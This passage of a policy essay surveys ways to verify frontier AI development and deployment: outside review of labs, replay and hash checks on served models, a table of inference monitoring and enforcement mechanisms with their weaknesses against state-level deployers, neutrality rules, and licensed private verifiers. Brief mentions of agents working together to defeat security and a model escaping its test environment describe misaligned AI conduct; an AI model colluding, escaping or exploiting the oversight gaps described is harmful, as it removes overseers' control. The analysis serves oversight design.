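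No reader of the public version could have discovered that last point, so even a light review was worthwhile. The overall verdict is reassuring only because the models' capabilities are limited, so that reassurance will not last as they improve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

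METR had much better access for that study, including interviews with staff and internal data on unreleased models. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) was blunter in May, when it found that the previous report on the same risk did not adequately support its conclusion. METR is evidently willing to disagree with a company that controls its access, but thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

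### Cost, secrecy, goodwill and immature tests

Developers may object that review at each stage takes too much time and money. Testing a finished model does delay its release, but assessors can study checkpoints while training continues. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, adds that a company planning an expensive run already has most of the relevant documents, and that preparing them for outsiders would cost a small fraction of the run. The shortage of assessors is a harder objection to answer. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. Large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison,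 have whole teams of resident examiners.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, since post-training methods are among a developer's most valuable assets. Some information is valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of lines of chain of thought. An assessor can study it on the developer's machines, which limit how much the assessor can copy. But an algorithmic trick may fit in one sentence, and once an assessor has read it, only a confidentiality agreement protects it. Developers could start by giving access to old runs, or to the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. They could also run the assessor's search prompts over the data themselves and return only the scores, though the assessor would probably need to see some raw data to write good prompts.

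Belfield deals with what a company could disclose before training starts. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to assess risks before and during training, to be open about how they do it, and to give trusted bodies such as their home governments the details that are too sensitive to publish. Belfield's list of what to share includes:

- the expected dates of the run and the computing power it will use;
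- the datasets, and whether they contain biological sequences;
- the expected level of capability, and the plan for monitoring risks during training;
- the location and security of the data centre;
- the evaluators, their resources, and how many weeks they will have.

A company might say publicly that its security meets its commitments and tell only the government how. Computing power, data and duration together roughly predict capability, so outsiders could compare the items and ask about any mismatch. After the run, they could also check whether the evaluators got the weeks they were promised. This takes little effort and would turn a vague promise of testing into a verifiable claim. For the items companies guard most closely, however, Belfield mostly says that the advantages and disadvantages must be weighed, and leaves that to others.

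Voluntary review also lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and has some staff with close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Wider participation would help a little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Once that is normal, a company that refuses will stand out, but it could still refuse unless the law gave auditors a right of entry.

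The tests are immature, and access alone will not fix that. Nobody knows how much cleaning up of a model's reasoning is acceptable, so a process review has no clear standard for passing. Assessors need access to develop better methods, but developers hesitate to grant it to people whose methods are unproven. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety cases because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to act more like scientists by generating new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that others can judge both the company and the investigator.

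The case for outside review conflicts with the developers' case for redaction. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot of METR's November study and made it harder for others to check. McCandlish defended the decision by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown rivals how to speed up too. The second reason is a safety argument, and not an obviously bad one. But the public cannot tell whether it justified each redaction, because the evidence is in the redacted parts.

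## The case for standards that cover inference

Assessors could review every stage of a model's training and still underestimate what it can do, because the same weights achieve more when someone uses more computation to run them. If a model writes a working exploit in 5% of its attempts, an evaluator who allows only one attempt would call it weak, but a user who makes 100 independent attempts and tests each one has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 99.4%.

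Long reasoning has a similar effect, as do the tools and scaffolds that training transcripts leave out. Ansari (2026) therefore argues in *Beyond Training* that oversight misses much of the risk if it ends with training, as the legal thresholds for training computation do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) can pass abilities to a model whose own training run looks modest. It also cites a report that inference takes about four times as much computation as training.

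*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) shares the concern, but notes that many techniques for using more inference computation reach a plateau. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might not be able to use most of it. Those plateaus have probably moved since March 2025, but making a hundred attempts still doesn't help if the model never succeeds. This is a reason to keep overseeing training while extending oversight to inference.

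### Tang's three steps

In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a way to check model releases (Tang, August 2026). SpaceXAI had invited Tang to help publish the "For You" recommendation engine of the social network X. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Elon Musk had promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that the running system matched the published code. Tang points out that publishing the engine's weights could help fraudsters and would still not establish which system X had released.

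Releases of AI models have the same gap: outsiders cannot match the tested model to the one in service, or tell whether the test transcript is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems that have reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The maker lists a hash for every component, so two copies with the same list have the same contents. Tang calls this the norm for proprietary systems, which seems generous, but the comparison is still useful. Tang proposes three steps:

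1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's name and uses deterministic inference, so that a checker can replay a request and get the same answer.
2. The developer runs the system-card tests inside a TEE, which produces an unalterable record of the full transcripts, hashes of the inputs, and an attestation.
3. The developer puts an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow, with a schedule for disclosing it that the developer fixes in advance. Disclosure might come once public models already surpass the system on every tracked risk. Anyone could then check the hash and replay the tests.

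Before disclosure, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model produced a particular answer.

Some of the technical parts that such a standard would need already exist. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted the kind of fix for nondeterminism that Thinking Machines described. *LLM-42* proposes a different fix, in which the server generates text quickly, replays it in fixed-size windows, and releases only the words that the replay reproduces.

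The second step has a close precedent. The day before Tang's article appeared, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a proprietary model in a protected environment that kept the questions from leaking into later training. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with unreleased prompts on protected graphics chips in Google's cloud. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so the pilot is weak evidence that TEEs can handle the largest ones.

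Tang does not name an escrow holder or a penalty for missing the disclosure date. The package as a whole is still an idea.

### A model that changes after its tests

Suppose a developer tests Model 4.5 in a TEE in March, and the hash of its weights begins 7a3f. The developer releases the model as "Model 4.5-7a3f". In May, to save money, it quietly switches to a compressed copy whose hash begins c219.

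An honest developer would rename the model 4.5-c219, so customers would see that the March tests do not cover it. But the hash in a name is only text that the server sends, and a dishonest developer would keep the old name. Without a further check, the hash exposes only honest changes and careless mistakes.

Replaying a saved request can expose the dishonest developer. Suppose a customer has saved a request from May, along with the settings and the answer. A checker runs the request with the same settings on the real 7a3f weights, and the new answer matches the old one for 40 words and then diverges. If inference is fully deterministic, one different word shows that something changed. Until the developer discloses the 7a3f weights, though, this check works only if the developer gives a trusted outsider access to them.

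The TEE record covers only March, so it cannot be used to detect the switch. It does prevent the developer from claiming later that c219 was the model it tested.

If the developer discloses the escrowed copy in 2029, anyone can confirm that its hash is 7a3f, replay the March tests, and find that it does not reproduce the May answer. This evidence would be strong but several years late. A zero-knowledge proof could expose the switch in May, because the developer could not prove that 7a3f produced an answer that came from c219. This would require that the customer have a right to demand such proofs and that the developer be able to afford them.

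A hash that covers only the weights can't be used to detect changes elsewhere in the system. The developer could remove a safety filter or add a powerful tool, and the hash would stay the same. Such a hash would not have helped in the GPT-5.5 case, where AISI could not verify the final safeguards.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveys the wider set of tools for overseeing inference. Ansari sorts them into monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system does; verification, which gives reasons to trust that evidence; and enforcement, which limits what the system can do. The survey covers 20 of 27 candidate tools, each with at least one academic source and some vendor evidence, which could be evidence that no vendor offered the tool. The vendor evidence is documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's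 Bedrock as of May 22, 2026.

Ansari rates readiness on a four-point scale:

1. Currently deployable: a major provider has the underlying commercial technology in production.
2. Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up.
3. Requires R&D: key components are missing, and the work may take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the mechanism is an academic concept with no production version.

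The vendor column below counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because Ansari examined Amazon's documentation less closely. The last column gives the rating against a highly capable, state-level deployer, meaning a state that runs the model itself and wants to evade oversight.

| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness | Vendors (of 3) | Against a state-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | | | |
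| Token accounting | Counts the tokens in each request and answer | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Workload classification | Infers the type of task from which parts of the model are active | 2 | 0 | Inadequate |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Counts reasoning tokens and reused computation separately | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Distributed-inference monitoring | Tracks which region served a request | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
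| Account identity and tracing | Links requests to a customer | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Power and cost monitoring | Measures energy and cost per request | 4 | 0 | Inadequate |
| **Verification** | | | | |
| TEE attestation | Attests that inference ran in a TEE | 2 | 1 | Partial |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove that a given model produced an answer | 3 | 0 | Inadequate |
| Output certificates | Tie each answer to its input, model and hardware | 3 | 0 | Inadequate |
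| Signed tool calls and agent traces | Reveal tampering with an agent's reasoning or tool calls | 1 | 2 | Partial |
| Evaluation reporting | Reports which tests a model took and the results | 1 | 2 | Inadequate |
| Retrieval provenance | Logs the sources behind an answer | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Exposes the model's reasoning for inspection | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| **Enforcement** | | | | |
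| Licensing and access control | Restricts who can use a model | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Output filtering | Blocks or changes forbidden answers | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Jurisdiction limits | Restrict where inference runs | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Rate limits | Cap how much each customer can use | 1 | 3 | Partial |
| Action permissions | Check an agent's actions against a policy | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
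| Tool sandboxing | Isolates the tools an agent runs | 1 | 3 | Inadequate |
| Off-switch | Suspends a customer or withdraws a model | 1 | 2 | Inadequate |

A second rater, an engineer new to the work, independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five (71.4%) and differed by one point on the other two. Given how often each rater used each rating, chance alone would have produced 38.8% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.714 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388), or 0.53. A weighted version, which Ansari chose in advance, treats one-point differences as minor and comes to 0.74. With only seven mechanisms, a single changed rating moves the weighted figure by about 0.13.

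Ansari and the second rater disagreed on signed agent traces and chain-of-thought monitoring. Ansari rated both "currently deployable", while the second rater rated both "near-term". Using the more cautious ratings would have reduced the number of deployable mechanisms from 15 to 13.

### Why fifteen is less than it sounds

Companies mostly use the fifteen "currently deployable" technologies for billing, preventing abuse or managing capacity. Ansari repeatedly points out that the rating does not mean a regulator could rely on them.

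In evaluation reporting, none of the vendors signs its test results cryptographically, so readers have to trust whoever produced the report, which is the problem verification is supposed to solve. One of the products behind the rating, OpenAI's Evals platform, was also due to close on November 30, 2026. Signed agent traces have a similar weakness. Anthropic's signatures let its own servers confirm that Claude wrote a block of reasoning, but they don't give outsiders independent proof. For chain-of-thought monitoring, Anthropic can return reasoning text to customers, OpenAI returns only summaries, and Google's API returns an encrypted signature. Even the full text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

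The vendor evidence is also fairly thin. Ansari confirmed each feature by keyword search and did not read the documentation in full. Amazon's was a single guide of about 4,800 pages. In the vendor count, Ansari credits OpenAI with monitoring where inference runs, but acknowledges when describing that mechanism that OpenAI has no native version of it.

The mechanisms Tang's proposal needs are among the least mature. Ansari rates TEE attestation as near-term and zero-knowledge proofs as requiring R&D, and has no entry for replay. Ansari attributes the delay in TEE attestation mainly to product decisions. Cloud companies already offered protected machines in May, but none of the four vendors let customers use them through its ordinary model interface. The Gemini pilot makes this explanation more plausible.

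Ansari also rates each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners at three levels of capability. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a state-level user. Against a state-level deployer, none is adequate, three are partial and seventeen are inadequate, usually because such a deployer can run the model on its own machines, where no provider's meters, filters or account checks apply. These ratings are one person's judgements, not the results of attacks, and the second rater did not check them. The overall pattern is hard to dispute, though the partial rating for rate limits looks generous, since a state with its own data centre need not accept anyone's quota.

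The outlook is better for ordinary commercial providers, but a regulator would first have to define its terms. A rule requiring "output filtering" would mean something different at each company. Amazon sells a configurable filter, Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a separate moderation service that customers can call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm.

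### What an inference standard would have to fix

For verification, the most useful standard would define what counts as a faithful replay, starting with how to identify the model. A hash of the weights alone covers too little, but a single hash of everything would change every day if a hidden instruction included the date. Separate hashes for the weights and each surrounding component, as in the software lists Tang describes, would avoid both problems.

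The standard must also specify numerical precision. Many models run in BF16, a compact number format with about two or three significant digits. In BF16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format cannot represent 257. The larger FP32 format can, but it needs twice the memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) treats precision and the number of graphics chips as possible causes of different results, and measures how much accuracy varies across 12 set-ups at each precision. A standard would therefore have to name the number format, the type and number of chips, and the software version.

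A standard must also cover sampling settings. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software picks one at random. Settings such as temperature control how often it picks unlikely words. If nobody records the seed that determines the random draws, a provider can attribute almost any odd answer to chance. *DiFR* (2025) has the provider and the checker use the same seed, and compares the provider's words with those a trusted reference program predicts. A standard would need to designate the reference program.

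Exact replay will not always be possible, so the standard has to specify how much numerical error it permits. Suppose the provider's model gives "Queens" a probability of 50.6% and "New York" 49.4%. The software picks "Queens" for any random number below 0.506, and the seed produces 0.505. On the checker's slightly different hardware, the probability of "Queens" is 50.4%, so the same draw picks "New York" and an honest provider fails an exact comparison. The standard could allow mismatches where the draw falls within, say, 0.2 percentage points of the boundary, and have the checker continue from the provider's word so that one harmless difference does not cause more mismatches later. But a wider margin also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to make small changes undetected.

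The log must give the checker the full input, including hidden instructions, and the settings, seed, output and component hashes. For an agent, it must also contain what each tool returned, because a web page the agent read may have changed since. Providers must also keep the log long enough for it to be inspected. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, which is too short for an inspection three months later.

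Finally, the standard has to specify who may replay the inference. Customers have the answers but cannot replay it without the weights, and the provider could replay it but has a reason to lie about the result. A designated laboratory could hold the weights, or control a replay run on the provider's premises. The choice depends as much on authority as on technology. Ansari argues that attestation cannot be credible when companies regulate themselves without an independent certifier, but that countries acting together could recognise a shared certifier.

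### Privacy and models that run locally

Checking inference means keeping records of what people ask AI systems, including questions about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Ansari thinks that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data protection regulation would allow enough monitoring. Banks already monitor individual payments under international rules, which could serve as a precedent, but a payment record usually reveals much less than a conversation.

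Checking a model's identity does not require reading strangers' conversations. Inspectors can send their own requests from ordinary-looking accounts, and customers can volunteer answers they have saved. The provider could publish a daily Merkle root of its logs instead of the logs. A trusted execution environment might replay a private conversation without any person seeing it, although the Gemini pilot used test prompts, not customers' data. These methods do not answer the objection to monitoring for misuse, which requires a person or program to examine what users write. A standard should treat identity checks and misuse monitoring separately.

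Inference standards are harder to apply to open-weight models, because someone who downloads a model and runs it on a home computer has no provider to keep logs, apply filters or answer an inspector. Ansari accepts that the standards do not reach this use, and would leave it to controls on chips and exports. Supporters can reply that large-scale use still needs a data centre, and that standards could bind the companies that host open models there. That reply will weaken as small models improve and as networks get better at splitting inference among many people's machines. Checking commercial services is still worthwhile, because their customers need to know which model they are using.

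Tang's escrow step would add to the supply of open-weight models. Once the developer discloses the system, anyone can run it without the original filters or retrain it to stop refusing requests. The suggested trigger for disclosure is that public models already surpass the system on every tracked risk. This limits the added danger only if evaluators can measure those risks well and are tracking the right ones.

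## The case for many providers and many verifiers

An inference standard can help a customer find out which model answered, but it doesn't help if the provider cuts off access. In June 2025 Anthropic told Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran by default on a Claude model, that it would lose access to some Claude models within five days. Frustrated users left for competitors. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, though it never completed the purchase. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) points out that Anthropic had another possible motive, since it sells a competing tool, Claude Code.

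Supporters of having many providers don't want any one company to have so much power over the businesses that depend on it. Some make a similar argument about verification, and would rather license several private verifiers than rely on a single regulator.

### Outages, lock-in and refusals

Customers can also lose a service by accident. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) warn in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a cyberattack, a storm or one employee's mistake at any of the three could stop dozens of AI applications for hours or days. The affected businesses could not easily restart on another cloud, because the systems are not interoperable. A shared model can also do damage while running normally. If most hospitals used the same diagnostic model and its training data were flawed, they would all make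 the same plausible mistakes, with no rival model to reveal them.

Governments can cut off a supplier too. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk early in 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June. A contractor that had already tested and approved a second developer's model could have switched to it and kept working.

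The market for models is concentrated, though its leaders change. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI's share was 50% at the end of 2023. Sceptics of regulation see this turnover as evidence that competition works. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a company can do lasting harm to the start-ups that depend on it even if it leads for only a few months. Turnover mainly protects customers who can afford to switch, so the cost of switching seems to matter more than the market shares.

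### What the neutrality and antimonopoly proposals would require

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a sample statute, modelled on American telephone law, for companies that offer foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build applications). A provider could not discriminate unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers in price, access, speed, reliability or the versions of a model it offers them. It could still sell faster service at a higher price, but it could not favour its own products or companies in which it has invested. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and on quality. The draft also forbids a provider to:

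- bundle access to a model with a product the model does not need;
- favour its affiliates when computing capacity is short;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it.

Such a rule might not have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, though Ramzanali and Rajan write that it would have. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to belong to its main rival is not in the same situation as other customers. A spokesperson also said that Anthropic was saving its capacity for sustainable partnerships, and a court would have had to determine how scarce that capacity was.

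A neutrality rule must also leave providers free to cut off dangerous customers quickly. The draft includes exceptions for this purpose, covering foreign adversaries, entities under sanctions, and fraud and security incidents, but the last is misworded. Read literally, it means that the law does not require providers to protect against malicious activity, though it was evidently meant to permit them to do so. A provider that suspended an account over a suspected cyberattack would then have to argue that its discrimination was reasonable. The draft also defines "foundation model" so broadly, with no minimum size, that the term could cover an ordinary spam filter.

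Narechania and Sitaraman propose a wider set of tools. Structural separation would bar cloud companies from also selling models and applications, much as a 1906 law barred American railroads from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Nondiscrimination rules would require companies to serve every customer at posted prices, and regulators might sometimes set those prices. Interoperability rules could establish a common programming interface, so an application written for an OpenAI model could switch to a Google model with little rewriting. A public option would be a government-run cloud that competes with the private ones.

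Narechania and Sitaraman regard neutrality as second best to separation because it is harder to enforce. A regulator can easily see whether a cloud company also sells models. To enforce neutrality, it has to examine how the company treats each customer, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on. In AI, even the customer may find it hard to see the difference in treatment. A provider could give a competitor's application slower service, or serve the competitor a compressed copy of the model without saying so. An inspector would need to send the same requests through both companies' accounts and compare the answers, so a neutrality law would depend on tests for model substitution.

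### Licensing private verifiers

The leading proposals for verifiers rely on a market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that its rules would tend to become more complex and expensive. It proposes that the government license several private bodies, which would compete on cost and method. One might specialise in open-weight models and another in start-ups that build agents. The idea draws heavily on a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

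Developers could choose to adopt a licensed body's standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue them for harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball compares this to telephone fraud, whose victims cannot sue the telephone company. If a customer used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners could not recover their losses from the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable if the model escaped from its own test environment and defrauded the pensioners. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage.

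Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes a similar scheme and calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government consults the public and sets the outcomes it wants, and the IVOs work out how to test for them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes this as separating the builder, the tester and the standard-setter. Fathom's scheme gives elected governments more say than Ball's, in which the private bodies write the standards and lawmakers might add targets later, such as a maximum number of incidents.

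California adopted part of the idea on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a bill that Fathom sponsored. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much more modest than either proposal.

| | Ball | Fathom | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | A government commission | A state or federal government | California's Government Operations Agency |
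| Who sets the outcomes | Mainly the verifiers | The government, with public feedback | The law sets none; working groups advise on standards |
| Who writes the tests | The verifiers | The verifiers | The verifiers, who submit their methods when they apply |
| Who pays | Left open | Left open | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
| What the developer gains | Immunity from lawsuits over misuse by users | A seal of approval, and legal protection if the state offers it | A court may take the audit into account |
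| How a verifier loses its licence | For negligence, such as ignoring violations | For losing its independence from industry | Under procedures the agency must write, covering conflicts of interest, false statements, poor work and security lapses |

### How California's bill shrank, and the bills elsewhere

The legal protection offered to developers changed more than any other provision before the legislation reached the governor. In the version summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have licensed verifiers for three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That bill stalled in 2025, and its backers told Axios in *Bill spotlight* (2025) that they would change the legal protection and try again.

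By July 2026 the presumption was gone. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), describes a new state commission that would have written two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a stricter one for safety. The legislature later dropped the commission too. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. A victim's lawyer might also want to see the auditor's findings, which could deter a cautious developer from hiring an auditor.

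SB 813 does not require anyone to do so. When Newsom signed it, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that industry should not "grade its own homework", as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but SB 813 still allows companies to do that. Bauer-Kahan's companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months.

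Newsom soon sought to speed up the process with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18. The order cites apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI and agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. According to Mondaq, it brings the deadline for IVO licensing rules forward from January 2028 to May 2027. Newsom also asked the agency to recommend, by November 16, whether to adopt a much more demanding system than the one the legislature passed, in which IVOs would be stationed inside frontier laboratories and check the companies' risk assessments.

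Other states have gone less far:

- Virginia ordered a study. Its law directs a legislative commission to assess whether an IVO framework is feasible and to report by November 1, 2026, according to the bill tracker PRIA. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes the same bill as creating the framework itself, which is not what the enacted version does.
- Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme in spring 2026, as Fathom announced.
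- In Ohio, a House committee heard Fathom argue for a voluntary bill, HB 628, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI*.
- In Minnesota, Fathom has put the same voluntary model to legislators.

Representative Lori Trahan wants the federal government to accredit private organisations that would work inside frontier laboratories and call in enforcers when companies fall short, according to a statement thezvi quotes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. The software company Airia says in *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit* that a draft bill by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte would use state-licensed independent verification organisations and override the states' own rules for developers for three years.

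### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one, and a verifier that wants customers has a reason to be lenient. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that developers lose their legal protection if their verifier loses its licence. Suppose developers A and B both use a lax verifier, and B's model causes a major harm. The commission can revoke the verifier's licence, which exposes A to lawsuits as well. A therefore has a reason to avoid lax verifiers.

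This threat might deter a developer from joining an obviously negligent verifier, but it becomes less credible as the verifier grows. If one verifier had certified every large developer, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would face great pressure not to do it. Developers might then be safer with the most popular verifier than with the most careful one. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so moderate leniency would go largely unpunished.

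The threat also works only if developers have something to lose. SB 813 gives them so little protection that losing it would hardly matter, though this also makes a lax verifier's certificate less valuable. A state that offers more protection will attract more developers and make a lenient certificate more valuable, so it needs to control verifiers more strictly.

SB 813 forbids verifiers from accepting fees that depend on their findings. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but a verifier that writes a critical report may still lose next year's contract.

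Pollution auditing offers good experimental evidence on this problem. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated a random sample of the measurements (back-checks), and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

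Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. According to the back-checks, 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the main result does not show how much each contributed.

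The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses and pays them. SB 813 includes none of the experiment's main changes. Central payment would be the easiest to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the agency could pay the verifiers from it. Random assignment is harder because there are few frontier developers and qualified auditors, and an auditor may need months to learn how a laboratory works. A regulator could still exclude firms with conflicts of interest and assign a qualified one for a fixed term of several years.

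Whether back-checks would work depends on the claim being checked. A second team can re-run a training segment or repeat a test on a saved checkpoint, much as a second inspector can re-measure emissions from the same chimney. But two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a safety case is convincing, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. If a regulator penalised auditors for such disagreements, they might learn to copy one another.

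Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, so a plant could not avoid a stricter auditor by opting out, the way a developer in a voluntary scheme can. The lesson therefore applies better to mandatory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, than to the voluntary schemes that Ball and Fathom propose.

Anthropic now supports mandatory outside evaluation of advanced models. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the company's proposed framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk report, and publish their own view of the risk, including whether the redactions were appropriate. These would be valuable protections, but the ban on financial interests would need to specify whether it covers an evaluator that depends on the developer's fees.

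### More hosts to check, and mistakes in common

Having many providers makes some kinds of verification harder. Suppose each host of an open model independently has a 2% chance of serving the wrong version. With 26 hosts, the number of endpoints that *API-TAIL* tested, the chance that at least one serves the wrong version is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. Inspectors would have to audit every host, but they could also compare the hosts' answers and start with any host whose answers differed from the rest.

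Intermediaries can also substitute one model for another. Windsurf's customers can choose from more than 20 models, and they depend on Windsurf to send each request to the model they picked. The common interface that Narechania and Sitaraman propose would make it easier for customers to leave an unreliable provider, but also for an intermediary to switch models without telling anyone. Rules that promote switching between providers would be safer if each answer carried evidence of which model produced it.

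Using several verifiers can greatly reduce missed violations if they check the same things and make different mistakes. Suppose three verifiers each miss 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss a given violation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all use the same flawed test and miss the same violations, together they still miss 10%.

Even a modest common blind spot removes most of the benefit. Suppose none of the verifiers can detect a certain kind of violation, which makes up 5% of the total. To reach an overall miss rate of 10%, each must also miss about 5.3% of the others. If those remaining errors are independent, the three together miss

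0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

which is about 50 times the figure for fully independent verifiers. Adding ten more with the same blind spot would not bring it below 5%. The same is true of rival states that install separate checking devices in a data centre but buy the chips from one manufacturer.

Extra verifiers also raise more false alarms. Suppose three independent verifiers each wrongly flag 5% of compliant developers and miss 10% of violations. If a flag from any of them triggers an investigation, about 14% of compliant developers (1 − 0.95³) will be investigated and 0.1% of violations will be missed. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut the share of compliant developers investigated to under 1%, but would raise the share of missed violations to 2.8%.

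These calculations assume that all three verifiers examine every developer. In the markets that Ball and Fathom describe, a developer needs only one certificate, so it could choose among three licensed verifiers and the public would get only one verifier's opinion. If the developer chose the most lenient, the public would be worse off than with an average one. OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors, but they study mostly different subjects, so one is unlikely to catch what another misses.

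A regulator could measure how often verifiers miss the same violations by giving three of them the same test models with 100 planted violations. If each missed ten and their errors were independent, there would probably be no violation that all three missed. If all three missed the same five, the regulator would know that it needed different methods more than additional verifiers.

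## The case against relying on technical verification

Adding independent verifiers reduces the number of undetected violations, but never to zero, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. Some sceptics think this is a political decision that better instruments cannot settle. Others object that regulators measure the wrong thing, that monitoring would give states too much power, or that the governments involved do not trust the tools.

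### How much doubt a government will accept

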